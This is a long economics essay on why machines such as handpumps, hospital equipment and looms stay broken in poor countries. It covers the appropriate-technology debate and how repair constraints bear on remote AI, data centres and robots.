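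Several surveys have found that pumps are more likely to work where villagers pay to use them. The fees may pay for repairs, but village committees may also stop collecting money once a pump breaks, as Foster and colleagues point out in their Kenyan study. In Liberia, where more than 90% of pumps were free to use or required payment only after a breakdown, fees were not significantly associated with whether a pump worked.

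A mechanic cannot fix every fault in a handpump borehole. For UPGro's *Contribution of physical factors to handpump borehole functionality in Africa* (2022), researchers took apart 145 handpump boreholes. The pump parts were in very poor condition overall, as one would expect from poor maintenance. But how easily water flows through the rock, and how the drillers built the borehole, also helped explain which boreholes gave little or unreliable water.

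### Broken equipment in hospitals

Hospitals in developing countries reported about 38% of their medical equipment out of service, according to inventories taken between 1986 and 2010 and compiled in 2011. That is lower than the 70% the World Health Organization has used for sub-Saharan Africa, and lower than the common claim that most medical equipment in poor countries is broken. The inventories list 112,040 pieces of equipment in sixteen countries, most of them in developing countries. The rate was 47% for X-ray machines and 32% for anaesthesia machines. National rates ran from under 1% in Costa Rica to 47% in Venezuela.

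Newer figures from Ethiopia are somewhat better. Woldeyohanins, Molla and colleagues (2025), in *The availability and functionality of medical equipment*, surveyed all eight of the most specialised public hospitals in the Amhara region in mid-2023. Of 2,259 devices, 25% did not work, and the share ranged from 13% to 43% across hospitals. Lack of parts and accessories accounted for about half of the failures. Difficulty installing the device accounted for another 17%, so some of the equipment counted as broken may never have worked in those hospitals.

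Lack of spare parts is a common complaint in hospitals too. *Strengthening biomedical engineering systems in sub-Saharan Africa* (Wainaina, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 assessment of the repair workshops of 63 hospitals in Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Tanzania. All the hospitals belonged to a programme that supplies equipment for newborn babies and trains technicians. The typical workshop had 62% of the tools on the researchers' list but only 15% of the spare parts. In 49 of the 63 hospitals, staff named lack of parts as the biggest barrier to repair.

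Hospitals with better-equipped workshops had somewhat more of their newborn equipment working in 2020–21, but by 2023 the link had disappeared. Wainaina and colleagues did not measure how long repairs took, so they cannot tell whether the better-equipped workshops repaired equipment faster.

Places with repair technicians often have spare parts too. *Effect of deploying biomedical equipment technician on the functionality of medical equipment* compares 22 government hospitals in rural Nepal, half of which had an equipment technician. Ten of the eleven hospitals without a technician had no spare parts, compared with four of the eleven with one. Technicians may order the parts, or better-run hospitals may be more likely to get both technicians and parts.

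Many hospitals make medical oxygen with concentrators, machines that extract it from the air. *A rapid facility-level assessment of oxygen systems* (Ijaz, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,884 health facilities in 39 low- and middle-income countries that survey teams visited between September 2022 and February 2023.

| | Clinics and health centres | District hospitals | Referral hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
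| Offer oxygen | 37% | 69% | 87% |
| Have a working concentrator (of those offering oxygen) | 67% | 82% | 89% |
| Had no oxygen at some point in the past three months (of those offering it) | 33% | 23% | 24% |
| Had oxygen throughout the past three months (of all facilities) | 24% | 52% | 67% |

These percentages count facilities, not machines, so a hospital with one working concentrator and five broken ones counts the same as a hospital with six that work. Staff reported the state of the equipment, and nobody checked it. Some facilities without a working concentrator may never have owned one, so the third of clinics that lacked one may not all be cases of failed repair.

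Oxygen equipment can last. *Cost-effectiveness and sustainability of improved hospital oxygen systems in Nigeria* describes a 2021 return visit to 12 hospitals that had taken part in an oxygen project. Eleven of the 12 children's wards had a working source of oxygen, as did all eight newborn wards. Twelve of the 15 concentrators listed on the children's wards worked.

### What a one-day visit misses

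Most of these figures come from someone visiting once and noting whether the machine works. A pump that runs for 100 days and then takes 25 days to repair looks the same in these figures as one that runs for four days and then takes one day to repair, because both work 80% of the time. The difference matters because a village can store enough water for a one-day breakdown but not for a 25-day one.

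A single visit also counts machines waiting for repair together with machines that everyone has given up on. In Kwale in 2013, 55% of the 571 pump sites had a working pump, 42% had one that gave no water, and the rest had switched to a motorised pump. Of the pumps that researchers matched to the records, 36% had been out of action for at least a year. If the same share applies to all the sites, only about 6% had a pump that had broken down within the past year. Without the long-broken pumps, uptime is 55 / (55 + 6), or about 90%.

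So repair in Kwale may have worked fairly well in the villages that still did it, but more than a third of villages had stopped. A parts shop would probably help the villages still making repairs more than those that had stopped, which may need a new borehole or someone to pay for a major overhaul.

Abandoned machines can make the share that is broken look too high or too low. Many hospitals have no system for disposing of equipment that is beyond repair, so old machines stay on the inventory and inflate the share that is broken. Surveys can miss abandoned pumps, however, which makes old pumps look more durable than they are. Researchers could not find 109 of the 559 pumps in the Kwale records for the study area. If all of these had failed, the share of dead pumps would be about 48% instead of 36%.

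Official records can understate how much equipment is broken. The health bureau in Amhara had records of 8,260 pieces of medical equipment, with 10% listed as not working. When supervisors visited hospitals in eight zones and checked 1,200 pieces, 31% did not work. In India, the ministry's data for the state of Bihar showed 1.9% of handpumps as broken, but a separate assessment in 2012 found 19.5%.

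Small solar lamps and home kits raise a similar problem. Companies know how many they have sold but often not how many still work. If a lamp lasts four years and sales have been steady for twelve, two-thirds of all the lamps ever sold will no longer work, even though none failed early. Researchers could therefore learn little about repair from a large share of dead lamps unless they also knew how old the lamps were when they failed and whether anybody had tried to fix them.

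Even an accurate count of working machines can overstate how good the service is, because a pump that gives only a trickle still counts as working. In *Alternative indicators of handpump functionality*, McManus, Lane and colleagues (2025) examined 1,682 handpumps in ten African countries and argue that a yes-or-no measure does not reflect the service people are supposed to get.

### Indian mills that neglected their looms

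In factories, the same firm usually owns, pays for and uses the machines. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 20 weaving plants near Mumbai (*Does Management Matter?*, 2013). Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems in each plant, then four more months helping managers adopt 38 standard practices in the 14 plants that belonged to randomly chosen firms.

About eight of the 38 practices dealt with machine upkeep, including servicing looms on a regular schedule, recording when and why they stopped, and keeping spare parts labelled and in stock. The rest covered things like quality control, yarn stocks, staff incentives and customers' orders.

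Within a year, output in the treated plants had risen by about 9% relative to the others, and productivity by about 17%. Productivity rose more because they also used less labour and material, partly as a result of having fewer flaws to mend in the cloth.

The trial cannot show whether better upkeep accounts for most of this gain or hardly any of it, because every treated plant received the whole package rather than the maintenance advice alone. Twenty plants are also far too few to separate the effects of 38 practices statistically. Keeping looms in good repair reduces flaws in the cloth, but so does checking the cloth every day and tracing each flaw to its source.

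The trial does show that nearby mechanics and parts are not enough. The mills were in one of India's main industrial regions, and their owners, like Ghana's private tractor owners, lost money when machines broke down. Yet many did not service their looms regularly. Bloom and colleagues think the owners mostly did not know about the practices or doubted that they would be profitable. The owners apparently underestimated the cost of breakdowns.

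### Who should have paid for the repair?

Economists call it a market failure when people would gain from a purchase that nobody makes, as can happen with repairs to shared handpumps. If a repair costs $200 and 400 people use the pump, each would need to pay only 50 cents, which is surely less than clean water is worth to them. But everyone can draw water once the pump works, whether or not they paid, so each household has a reason to let the others pay. In Cambodia, 20% of the pumps listed as communal did not work, compared with 5% of the private ones. This gap is consistent with the argument, though private pumps may differ in other ways, such as serving fewer people.

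Like the tractor dealer who needs 50 machines of one make, parts suppliers need enough similar pumps to serve. According to government figures, 9% of pumps in Bangladesh and 6% in India are broken, although the Indian figure is probably too low. Foster and colleagues suggest that dense populations with many pumps can support mechanics and parts sellers, and that shallow pumps like those common in Bangladesh are also cheaper to fix. They note that Guinea, where 18% of pumps are broken, a lower share than in most of sub-Saharan Africa, has a strict policy of using standard pumps.

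Aid donors often pay for machines without paying to keep them running. In allAfrica's *Handpumps Bring Water to Rural African Communities, but Many Are Broken* (2026), five operations researchers describe their work with charities that look after 3,584 pumps in Ethiopia, Malawi and the Central African Republic. Many donors fund programmes for only one or two years, which favours installing new pumps over maintaining old ones. Using a model based on past records, the researchers estimate that regular servicing would cost these charities no more than waiting for breakdowns and could cut downtime by up to 60% in some settings. The charities have not yet tested this in the field.

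Aid is probably the main reason hospitals have broken machines. *Access to Medical Devices in Low-Income Countries* reports that donations make up as much as 80% of medical devices in some of these countries. Donated machines often arrive without a service contract, and hospitals often lack the manuals. According to Scientific American, large donated devices can strain a hospital's outdated wiring. Of the 63 hospitals that Wainaina and colleagues assessed, 48 paid for spare parts mainly out of their own funds, so a donated machine leaves such a hospital with repair costs.

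Missing skills are harder to assign to either side. Hospitals, like Ghana's tractor dealers, may hesitate to train technicians who can then leave. But health ministries employ most of the technicians in the four African countries, and most of those hospitals have no workshop staff on site at night or at weekends, which is a matter of public budgets and staffing. The skills missing in the Indian mills were in management.

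Pumps and hospital devices have the same repair problem as tractors, but they spread anyway because governments and donors bought them. More than 184 million people in rural sub-Saharan Africa now rely on handpumps, even though about a quarter of the pumps are broken. Slow repair may deter some buyers who must use their own money, and counts of broken machines, like the tractor surveys, leave these people out. In the oxygen survey, 63% of clinics and health centres offered no oxygen, and nobody asked whether any had decided against a concentrator because there was no one to fix it.

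## Should poor countries use simpler machines?

If machines stay broken because nobody nearby can repair them or pay for the repair, buyers could choose different ones. *Appropriate technology* is technology that fits local wages, skills, materials and repair capacity. The idea grew into a movement in the 1970s, and economists still disagree about whether it helps poor countries or holds them back.

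### Schumacher's $100 workplace

The movement's best-known text is *Small is Beautiful* (1973) by E. F. Schumacher, a German-born economist who had worked for Britain's National Coal Board. Schumacher ranked technologies by the cost of equipping one worker. He used symbolic figures of $1 for a poor country's traditional tools and $1,000 for modern industry. He wanted a "$100-technology" in between, which would produce far more than hand tools and cost far less than an imported factory.

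He reckoned that in rich countries the equipment for one job cost about a year's pay, so a worker who saved a month's earnings every year could buy it in 12 years. If the equipment costs ten years' pay, saving at that rate takes 120 years, so people can't copy a neighbour who has it. He also thought that $1,000 technology destroyed traditional jobs much faster than it created modern ones.

He wanted equipment simple enough for people to understand, with "maintenance and repair on the spot". He argued that simple machines would also cope better with impure materials and make workers easier to train. These claims are plausible, but he offered no figures on breakdowns. Because he valued jobs above output, he would sometimes have accepted lower output in return for more work. He expected growth to make up the difference later, but he didn't show that it would.

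### Stewart on why the simple machine is hard to find

The development economist Frances Stewart gave the idea a firmer basis in *Technology and Underdevelopment* (1977). Firms design machines for rich countries, where wages are high, factories are large and skilled workers are plentiful. As those countries get richer, manufacturers stop making older, simpler models. Poor countries therefore often can't find a cheaper machine to buy, so somebody has to develop one.

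Some old machines are still worth having, though. According to the summary of her book in Village Earth's *Background Reading*, Stewart distinguished between machines that rich countries dropped because wages rose and machines made obsolete by better engineering. The first kind may still be worth buying where wages are low, but the second may be a bad buy anywhere.

She also treated technology as a package. Wangwe's (1979) review of the book, *Frances Stewart: Technology and Underdevelopment*, explains that an advanced machine brings imported inputs, supporting services and a need for skills that rich countries produce through very expensive education. Repair belongs in this package. In one of her case studies, Kenyan millers mostly used hammer mills and rarely bought roller mills, although roller mills were more efficient. *Productivity Differences* (Acemoglu and Zilibotti, 2001) cites the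 case and attributes it partly to the skill needed to operate and repair roller mills.

Wangwe found some of Stewart's guidance too crude to use. Stewart took the average investment per worker across the whole economy as the right amount, but the right amount surely differs between industries such as cement and tailoring.

Stewart herself later warned against choosing machines by a checklist. *Macro-Policies for Appropriate Technology in Developing Countries* (Stewart, 1987) lists the usual traits of appropriate technology as more labour, less capital, less skill, local materials, smaller scale and simpler products. A machine can have all of these and still be inferior. A capital-intensive factory might also earn foreign currency through exports, and so allow more jobs in the long run than a labour-intensive one.

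### When the simple machine wins

Suppose two machines can do the same amount of work in a year. The complex one costs $10,000 a year to own and needs one worker, while the simple one costs $2,000 a year and needs four workers.

| Yearly wage | Complex machine, one worker | Simple machine, four workers |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $11,000 | $6,000 |
| $20,000 | $30,000 | $82,000 |

The two machines cost the same when 10,000 + w = 2,000 + 4w, or at a wage w of about $2,700. Below that wage, a sensible owner buys the simple machine even if both are equally easy to repair.

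If the simple machine takes 2 days to repair and the complex one takes 20, as in the earlier uptime example, an owner needs 1.05 times as many simple machines or 1.5 times as many complex ones to make up for the downtime, with workers to match. The break-even wage rises to about $4,800. Slow repair then delays the switch to complex machines by about 15 years if wages grow by 4% a year, and prevents it altogether if wages don't grow.

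The numbers are invented, but the comparison shows how repair and low wages reinforce each other. It also shows why Schumacher's advice eventually stops applying, since a machine that suits a country at one wage can be the wrong one a generation later.

### Know-how made for somebody else

Economists later built formal theories in which technology from rich countries suits poor ones badly. Basu and Weil (1996), in *Appropriate Technology and Growth*, published in a journal in 1998, start from an idea that Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz put forward in 1969. They assume that know-how applies only to a particular combination of inputs, so learning to get more out of a $200,000 tractor doesn't help farmers who use hoes. Most models assume instead that better technology helps everyone who makes the product. As Lahiri, Ding and Chinzara (2018) explain in *Technology Adoption, Adaptation and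 Growth*, a country in Basu and Weil's model gains from a technique only if its capital per worker is close to that of the country where the technique was developed.

Technology then spreads slowly even if knowledge is free and adoption costs nothing. But as a poor country accumulates capital, it can use more of the know-how that others have already developed. Basu and Weil conclude that countries with the same policies eventually reach the same income, so their theory predicts a delay rather than a permanent stall.

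Acemoglu and Zilibotti focus on skill instead of capital. Leaving out the price of machines and the extra productivity of skilled workers, output per worker in their model is proportional to

(√(N_L × L) + √(N_H × H))²,

where L and H are the shares of unskilled and skilled workers, and N_L and N_H are the numbers of machine types that inventors have designed for each. Inventors earn their money in rich countries, so they divide their effort to match the workers there.

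If half the workers in the rich country are skilled, N_L and N_H are both 1, and output per worker is (√0.5 + √0.5)² = 2. If only a tenth of workers in the poor country are skilled, the same machines give (√0.9 + √0.1)² = 1.6, a fifth less. If inventors had put the same total effort into machines for the poor country, with N_L at 1.8 and N_H at 0.2, its output per worker would also be 2, so the whole gap in this example comes from which country the machines were designed for.

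Using real figures on skills and capital, Acemoglu and Zilibotti's full model predicted that output per worker in poor countries would be 28% of the American level. A standard model predicted 41%, and the true figure was 21%. They also compared productivity in 27 industries across 22 countries. Poor countries were furthest behind in the industries that use the least skill, where their productivity was 22% of the American level, compared with 30% in the industries that use the most. The model predicts this pattern. If poor countries simply lacked advanced technology, one would expect them to be furthest behind in the industries that use the most skill.

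In the 1960s, the American firm Cummins made a truck engine with partners in Japan and India. The Japanese plant soon matched American quality and cost, while costs at the Indian plant were 3.5 to 4.1 times higher. The main reason was apparently a difference in skill, although the plants also differed in many other ways.

Neither theory deals with repair. In Acemoglu and Zilibotti's main model, machines wear out the moment they are used, so there is nothing to repair. Slow repair would add to the mismatch they describe, but their figures can't show by how much.

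### A test with insects

Crop pests are a cleaner test of whether inventors neglect poor countries, because an insect's range doesn't depend on local wages or banks. The European maize borer attacks maize in the United States and Europe, and the maize stalk borer attacks it in sub-Saharan Africa. The toxins that biotechnology firms breed into maize kill only certain types of insect. *The New (More) Inappropriate Technology* (Acemoglu, 2022) cites figures from Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry showing 5,007 biotech patents related to the European borer and 5 related to the African one.

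*Inappropriate Technology* (Moscona and Sastry, 2025) combines data on where pests and plant diseases occur with data on patents, new plant varieties and farm output. An early version of the paper, excerpted in Verhoogen's *Should "Appropriate Technology" Be Revived?* (2022), found an average of 57 patents for each pest or disease present in the United States and 11 for each of the others. The average was 42 for those found only in the United States, 1.9 for those found only in India and 1.0 for those found only in Brazil.

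Moscona and Sastry then measured how much each crop's pests differ between pairs of countries. Where the pests differed more, fewer new varieties of that crop moved between the two countries, even after allowing for general differences between countries and between crops. Production was lower too. Using these estimates in a model, they conclude that inappropriate technology explains 15 to 20% of the differences in farm productivity between countries.

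This is the best evidence that research follows the needs of rich customers and that others are worse off as a result, though other causes account for at least 80% of the gap. The result supports Stewart's account of where technology comes from. It doesn't show that simpler machines would do better, because it concerns seeds, which don't need repair.

### The bush pump and the PlayPump

Two water pumps show what happens when designers take local conditions seriously, and when they only seem to.

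The Zimbabwe bush pump goes back to 1933, when Tommy Murgatroyd built a sturdy pump for the dry south-west of what was then Southern Rhodesia. Its handle works through a hardwood block that local workshops can cut. Peter Morgan redesigned the pump in the 1980s and did not patent it, and the government made it the national standard, so one set of parts served the whole country. In a well-known 2000 study, Marianne de Laet and Annemarie Mol describe pumps that kept giving water after losing some of their bolts.

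Zimbabwe installed tens of thousands of these pumps, which makes the design a success by most standards. But replacing a worn seal in the older versions meant hauling heavy steel pipes out of the borehole, which took a team with special tools. The country relied on paid pump mechanics and district teams for this work, and when the economy collapsed in the 2000s, the money ran out and many pumps stopped.

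The PlayPump, from South Africa, was a children's roundabout that pumped water into a raised tank as it turned. Advertisements on the tank were supposed to pay for maintenance. In 2006 American donors, including the US government, pledged $16.4 million, and the organisers aimed to install 4,000 pumps for 10 million people by 2010. Each pump would have had to serve 2,500 people, who would need 37,500 litres a day at 15 litres each. Even at the 1,400 litres an hour the makers claimed, children would have had to play for about 27 hours a day to pump that much, as the *Guardian* pointed out in 2009.

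Each PlayPump cost about $14,000, roughly four times as much as an ordinary handpump. When no children were playing, women had to push the roundabout. Villagers could not fix the pumps and had to report faults to a company. In Mozambique, journalists found pumps that had been broken for months. Advertising was meant to pay for maintenance, but few advertisers wanted to reach remote villages, so most of the money never came. The American charity behind the scheme wound down around 2010.

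The roundabout was not a particularly advanced machine. It failed because one distant company had the parts and the skills, and because advertising was meant to pay for repairs but there were no advertisers.

During the 1980s the World Bank and the United Nations Development Programme tested dozens of pump models against a standard called *village-level operation and maintenance*. The standard required that a village caretaker could look after the pump with a few tools and that factories in the country could make it. The Afridev, the pump in the Kenyan and Liberian studies, came out of this work. Its user can open it with one spanner and pull out the worn parts while the pipe stays in the ground.

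A handpump designed for easy repair lasted well in Kwale, yet about a quarter of Africa's handpumps are still out of action after decades of such designs. Easier repairs reduce the skill a village needs, but someone still has to pay for replacement parts such as seals.

### Does simple technology keep countries poor?

The economist Arghiri Emmanuel thought the movement for simpler machines was a mistake. In *Appropriate or Underdeveloped Technology?* (1982), he argued that technology suited to a poor country keeps it poor. Workers with simple machines produce little, and wages can't rise far above what workers produce. Low wages then make simple machines the profitable choice again. He wanted poor countries to get the most advanced technology they could, even if multinational companies brought it.

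Emmanuel's argument is strongest for goods that countries trade, where a low-productivity factory has to compete with the best in the world. But he assumes that the advanced machines will run, and most of the tractors at Ghana's state stations didn't. His policy also requires enough capital to equip more than a few workers, which was Schumacher's original worry.

Verhoogen, an economist at Columbia University, makes a more modern version of the objection. He agrees with much of Stewart's diagnosis but doubts the remedies. He argues that technologies improve through many small steps by competing firms, which a government research programme can rarely sustain by itself. He worries about steering industries toward technologies that stop improving or always lag behind the most advanced ones. He makes exceptions for farming and vaccines, where public research has worked, though at great expense.

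As evidence, he cites Gustavo de Souza's study of a Brazilian programme that taxed the leasing of foreign technology and subsidised innovation at home. The firms most exposed to the programme patented more and shifted their wage spending towards workers who had not finished school, as supporters of appropriate technology would hope. But their total employment fell by about 16% relative to other firms between 2000 and 2010. The programme combined a tax with a subsidy, so it isn't a pure test of locally suited technology, but it shows that such technology can reduce employment.

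Verhoogen's other example is Midea, a Chinese company that began by making bottle lids in 1968. It moved on to fans and air conditioners, always trying to reach the world frontier quickly, and in 2016 it bought the German robot maker Kuka. He presents this as an anecdote, and Midea is one exceptional success among many thousands of firms. It also started with the kind of simple product Schumacher would have approved of.

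Poor countries also have more options than they did in 1973. Rich countries then did 96% of the world's research, according to Stewart (2022) in *AT then and now*. China now spends 84% as much on research as the United States, and India spends more than Britain. Technology from countries with similar conditions should suit poor countries better, and Stewart cites the Indian pumps used throughout Africa. The cheap Chinese tillers in Bangladesh are another example. Such technology needs no special programme for poor countries, because its makers are designing for their own customers.

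### Hirschman's aeroplane

Albert Hirschman made a different argument against simple machines in *The Strategy of Economic Development* (1958). He saw poor maintenance as a typical failing of poor countries, but noticed that Colombia's airlines ran well while its roads fell apart. An airline that neglects its engines soon has a crash, whereas a neglected road just gets a little worse each year. So he thought poor countries might do better with technology that leaves little room for neglect, even if it is advanced. On this view, people are more likely to neglect a pump that still works with half its bolts missing.

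Roads fit his claim well. The World Bank's World Development Report for 1994 estimated that spending $12 billion on timely maintenance would have saved Africa $45 billion in road rebuilding over the previous decade. Hospital equipment fits it only loosely. A faulty anaesthesia machine is a more immediate danger than a faulty X-ray machine, and in the hospital inventories a smaller share of anaesthesia machines was out of service. But X-ray machines may be harder to repair.

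Aircraft support his argument less clearly than he suggested. For many years African airlines had accident rates several times the world average, so the danger of a crash did not reliably produce good maintenance. Unlike tractor owners, airlines also answer to insurers and to foreign authorities, who can bar them from their countries' airspace.

Handpumps are evidence against the simplest version of the claim. Everyone in a village knows at once when the pump stops, yet many pumps stay broken for a year or more. A later book by Hirschman suggests why.

 

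In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman argued that Nigeria's railways had got worse despite competition from lorries because the customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries instead of complaining. Villagers with a broken pump can similarly go back to a river or an open well. A visible breakdown leads to repair mainly when the person who can pay for the repair has no alternative to the machine.

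### Is AI the wrong technology for poor countries?

The economist Daron Acemoglu, Zilibotti's co-author, applied this debate to AI in a 2020 article for Project Syndicate. A few large companies in rich countries and China decide what AI is used for, and they aim much of it at replacing labour. Poor countries have plenty of cheap labour and little capital, so he called AI a classic case of inappropriate technology. He compared it to seeds bred for temperate farms.

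In his 2022 slides he went further and warned that AI could become the "mother of all inappropriate technologies". He argued that big data lets companies tailor inventions more closely to their own customers, and that the United States taxes software and equipment less than labour. New technology also increasingly rewards postgraduate skills, which poor countries lack most.

He did not think this was inevitable. AI could support teachers and health workers, or advise farmers. He called for a Green Revolution for AI, referring to the mid-century programmes, often led by scientists from poor countries, that bred high-yielding wheat and rice for those countries.

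One reply, based on the comparison of the two machines, is that if labour is cheap, firms in a poor country won't buy a machine that replaces it, so the machine itself destroys few jobs there. The damage would come if automated factories abroad took over the country's export orders, or if nobody developed the tools it needed. Acemoglu's case is largely about the tools nobody develops, and the pest study supports him by analogy, but nobody has measured the same effect for AI.

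His argument about capital also fits physical automation better than remote AI. A firm that wants a robot has to pay for the whole machine, while a user of remote AI can rent a few minutes on someone else's. Remote AI may also supply some of the skills whose scarcity causes the mismatch in Acemoglu and Zilibotti's model. On a 2022 panel with Acemoglu, Stewart likewise thought digital tools would be easier to adapt to local needs than older technology, though she expected global supply chains to keep pushing firms towards rich-country methods.

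More recently, in *Technology and Economic Development*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) model firms that copy techniques from the world frontier. Inappropriate technology is one of several obstacles that slow the copying, along with weak schools, poor management, bad institutions and scarce credit. In the model, a country with more of these obstacles ends up further behind, but in the long run it grows as fast as the frontier, because copying gets easier as the gap widens and there is more to copy.

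This is a lasting gap, not a stall. But the result depends on catching up being easier the further behind a country is. For machines that need local repair, it can instead get harder, as when a district has too few tractors to keep a parts dealer in business.

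## Which kinds of AI need repair nearby?

How much slow repair holds back AI depends on where the hardware is. A nurse in Tamale might use a model running in Ireland or in a data centre in Accra, and a farmer outside the city might hire a self-steering tractor. In these three cases, different things can break close to the user.

| | What can break nearby | Who could repair it | What happens in the meantime |
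|---|---|---|---|
| Remote AI on a phone | Screen, battery, charging port; the power to charge it; the mast or cable | Street repairers; the network company | The user borrows a phone or waits for a signal |
| A data centre in the country | Chips, fans and pumps, generators, switches | Its own staff, with parts from abroad | Other chips carry on, unless power or cooling fails |
| Physical automation | Motors, gearboxes, sensors, batteries, control electronics | A mechanic who travels to it, often with the maker's software | The work stops |

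### Why phones spread where tractors did not

Phones are complicated, made abroad and easy to drop, but they spread through Africa faster than almost any earlier machine. The continent had 16 million mobile phone subscriptions in 2000 and 376 million in 2008, according to Jenny Aker and Isaac Mbiti's *Mobile Phones and Economic Development in Africa* (2010). The number of users was lower because some people hold several subscriptions. The number of tractors in sub-Saharan Africa, excluding southern Africa, only tripled between 1961 and 2000.

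Price is the most obvious reason, since a basic handset costs a few tens of dollars and a used tractor about $10,000. Phones are also much easier to keep running. The owner can carry a broken phone to a repairer, but a mechanic has to travel to a broken tractor. A phone that breaks once a year and spends a day at a repair stall has an uptime of 99.7%. A day without a phone also rarely makes its owner lose a harvest, because he can put his SIM card in someone else's.

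Phone repairers also have more machines to work on. The parts dealer in the earlier example needed 50 tractors of one make in his district. A small market town has thousands of phones, which people use all year, and the same few parts fail in most of them. Steven Jackson, Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed and Mohammad Rifat found in *Learning, Innovation, and Sustainability among Mobile Phone Repairers in Dhaka, Bangladesh* (2014) that repairers in the city's markets mostly learned at another repairer's bench and salvaged parts from dead phones, much as roadside tractor mechanics do in Ghana.

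Street repair probably mostly followed the spread of phones, since nobody opens a phone stall in a town without phones. But cheap repair then kept second-hand handsets in use, so poorer people could buy them. The trade grew within a few years without a government programme, which is some evidence that scarce maintenance services grow quickly when the machine is cheap, common and portable.

The network behind the phone needs skilled repair, but a company that charges for calls and data loses money whenever its equipment is down, like Ghana's private tractor owners and unlike the ministry's stations. In March 2024 several undersea cables broke off Ivory Coast, and the internet slowed or stopped in about a dozen African countries, including Ghana. Repairs by ship took weeks, but operators restored much of the service within days by sending traffic along other cables, a backup that farmers rarely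 have when a hired tractor breaks down.

Repair is therefore a minor obstacle to remote AI, but there are others. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity at home, and many pay a kiosk to charge their phones. The GSMA, the mobile operators' association, estimated that about a quarter of people in the region used mobile internet in 2023, while about 60% lived within reach of a signal but did not use it. Handset prices and a lack of digital skills were among the main reasons. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also attributes slow adoption of AI in developing regions partly to weak electricity, connectivity and skills.

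### A data centre can carry its own repair shop

Chips in a data centre fail fairly often. The best public figures come from Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes training a language model on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Over 54 days, training had 419 unplanned interruptions, about one every three hours. Faults in the chips or their memory caused 220 of these. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would have a fault each year. Many faults clear after a restart, so the share of chips that need replacing is smaller. Chips used less intensively may also fail less often.

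Training is close to Kremer's O-ring case, because the chips work in step and one failure halts all of them. Even so, Meta's engineers had automated most of the recovery, and only three of the interruptions needed much work by hand. Answering users' questions is less vulnerable to failures, because if one chip fails, the others can handle the next question.

Suppose a data centre in a poor country has to wait 60 days for each replacement chip. If 9% of chips develop a fault each year, the average chip runs for about 4,000 days between faults, so its uptime is 4,000 / 4,060, or 98.5%. The operator could cover the loss by buying 2% more chips. The same formula gave a tractor with 20-day repairs an uptime of 67%. Slow repair reduces the tractor's uptime more because the tractor breaks down a hundred times as often.

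A large data centre also has enough machines of one kind to support its own technicians. In 2025 Cassava Technologies, an African technology company, announced that it would install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa. At Meta's rate, that many chips would produce about five faults a week, enough to keep a repair team in practice and use spare parts regularly. A hospital with a single server of eight chips would see a fault about every 16 months, which would hardly justify employing a technician, and keeping a spare chip would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

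Power and cooling are the weaker points, because a failure in either can shut down the whole site. In the Uptime Institute's surveys, data-centre operators blame power for about half of their most serious recent outages and cooling for a smaller share. Where the grid is unreliable, a data centre runs on diesel generators for many hours and so depends on clean fuel, filters and mechanics. Ghana's tractor owners have trouble getting these, but a company with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips has more reason to pay for them. Users can also switch to a data centre abroad while the local one is down, if the law lets them send their data there.

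### A robot on a factory floor and a robot in a field

Physical automation is the kind of AI most like the tractor. A machine that moves has motors, gearboxes and bearings that wear. Its batteries lose capacity with each charge, and dust and mud cover its cameras and sensors. The maker can sometimes correct software faults over the internet, but a worn gearbox has to be physically repaired or replaced.

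Failure rates vary widely with the setting. Makers of factory robot arms commonly quote tens of thousands of running hours between failures. At eight hours a day, 50,000 hours is about 17 years, so a factory could wait months for a repair and still lose little production. But the makers' figures cover only the arm, not the grippers, conveyors and sensors around it, which also stop production when they fail.

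Robots have done much worse outdoors. Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy's *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (2005) pooled ten studies of ground robots in search-and-rescue and military use. The robots ran for an average of 6 to 20 hours between failures. In one study, half the failures were in the parts that move the robot or handle objects, such as tracks and arms, and in another 54% were in the control system.

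These figures are more than twenty years old, and today's machines are surely better, but they still show how much repair time can matter. A robot that works eight hours a day and fails every 20 hours runs for two and a half days between failures. Its uptime is 56% if each repair takes 2 days and 11% if each takes 20. If it were ten times as reliable, its uptime would be 93% with 2-day repairs and 56% with 20-day repairs. So a field robot that is reliable enough for a farm near its dealer might still stand idle nearly half the time in Wa East.

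Robots are nonetheless moving out of the factory. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026), makers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before. Many of them work in warehouses, which are easier for robots than maize fields because they have flat floors and staff on hand.

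### Who uses AI, and who has robots

Anthropic publishes an index of where people use its chatbot, Claude. The index divides a country's share of Claude conversations by its share of the world's working-age people, so a country that uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population scores 1. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) gives August 2025 scores of 7 for Israel, 4.57 for Singapore, 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. More than half of India's use was for coding, compared with roughly a third worldwide, which suggests that much of India's use came from software workers.

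Anthropic (2026) found that income per head still explained the differences between countries well. By mid-2026 Australia led the index, with more than six times the Claude use expected for its population (Tarre 2026, *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*).

Many people who use AI have never tried Claude. Microsoft estimates how many working-age people use any generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. Its latest report covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026 the share was 18.8% worldwide, 28.8% in the richer countries of the global North and 16.2% in the global South, as the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *微软报告* (2026). The gap between North and South was widening, but the North's share was still less than twice the South's, while Claude use differed twentyfold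 between Singapore and Nigeria. The two comparisons cover different groups of countries, but Comin and Mestieri found a similar contrast between starting to use older technologies and using them heavily.

Factory robots are far more concentrated in a few countries. Factories worldwide had 5 million robots in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). China installed 354,000 of these, or 59%. China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany together accounted for about four-fifths of the total.

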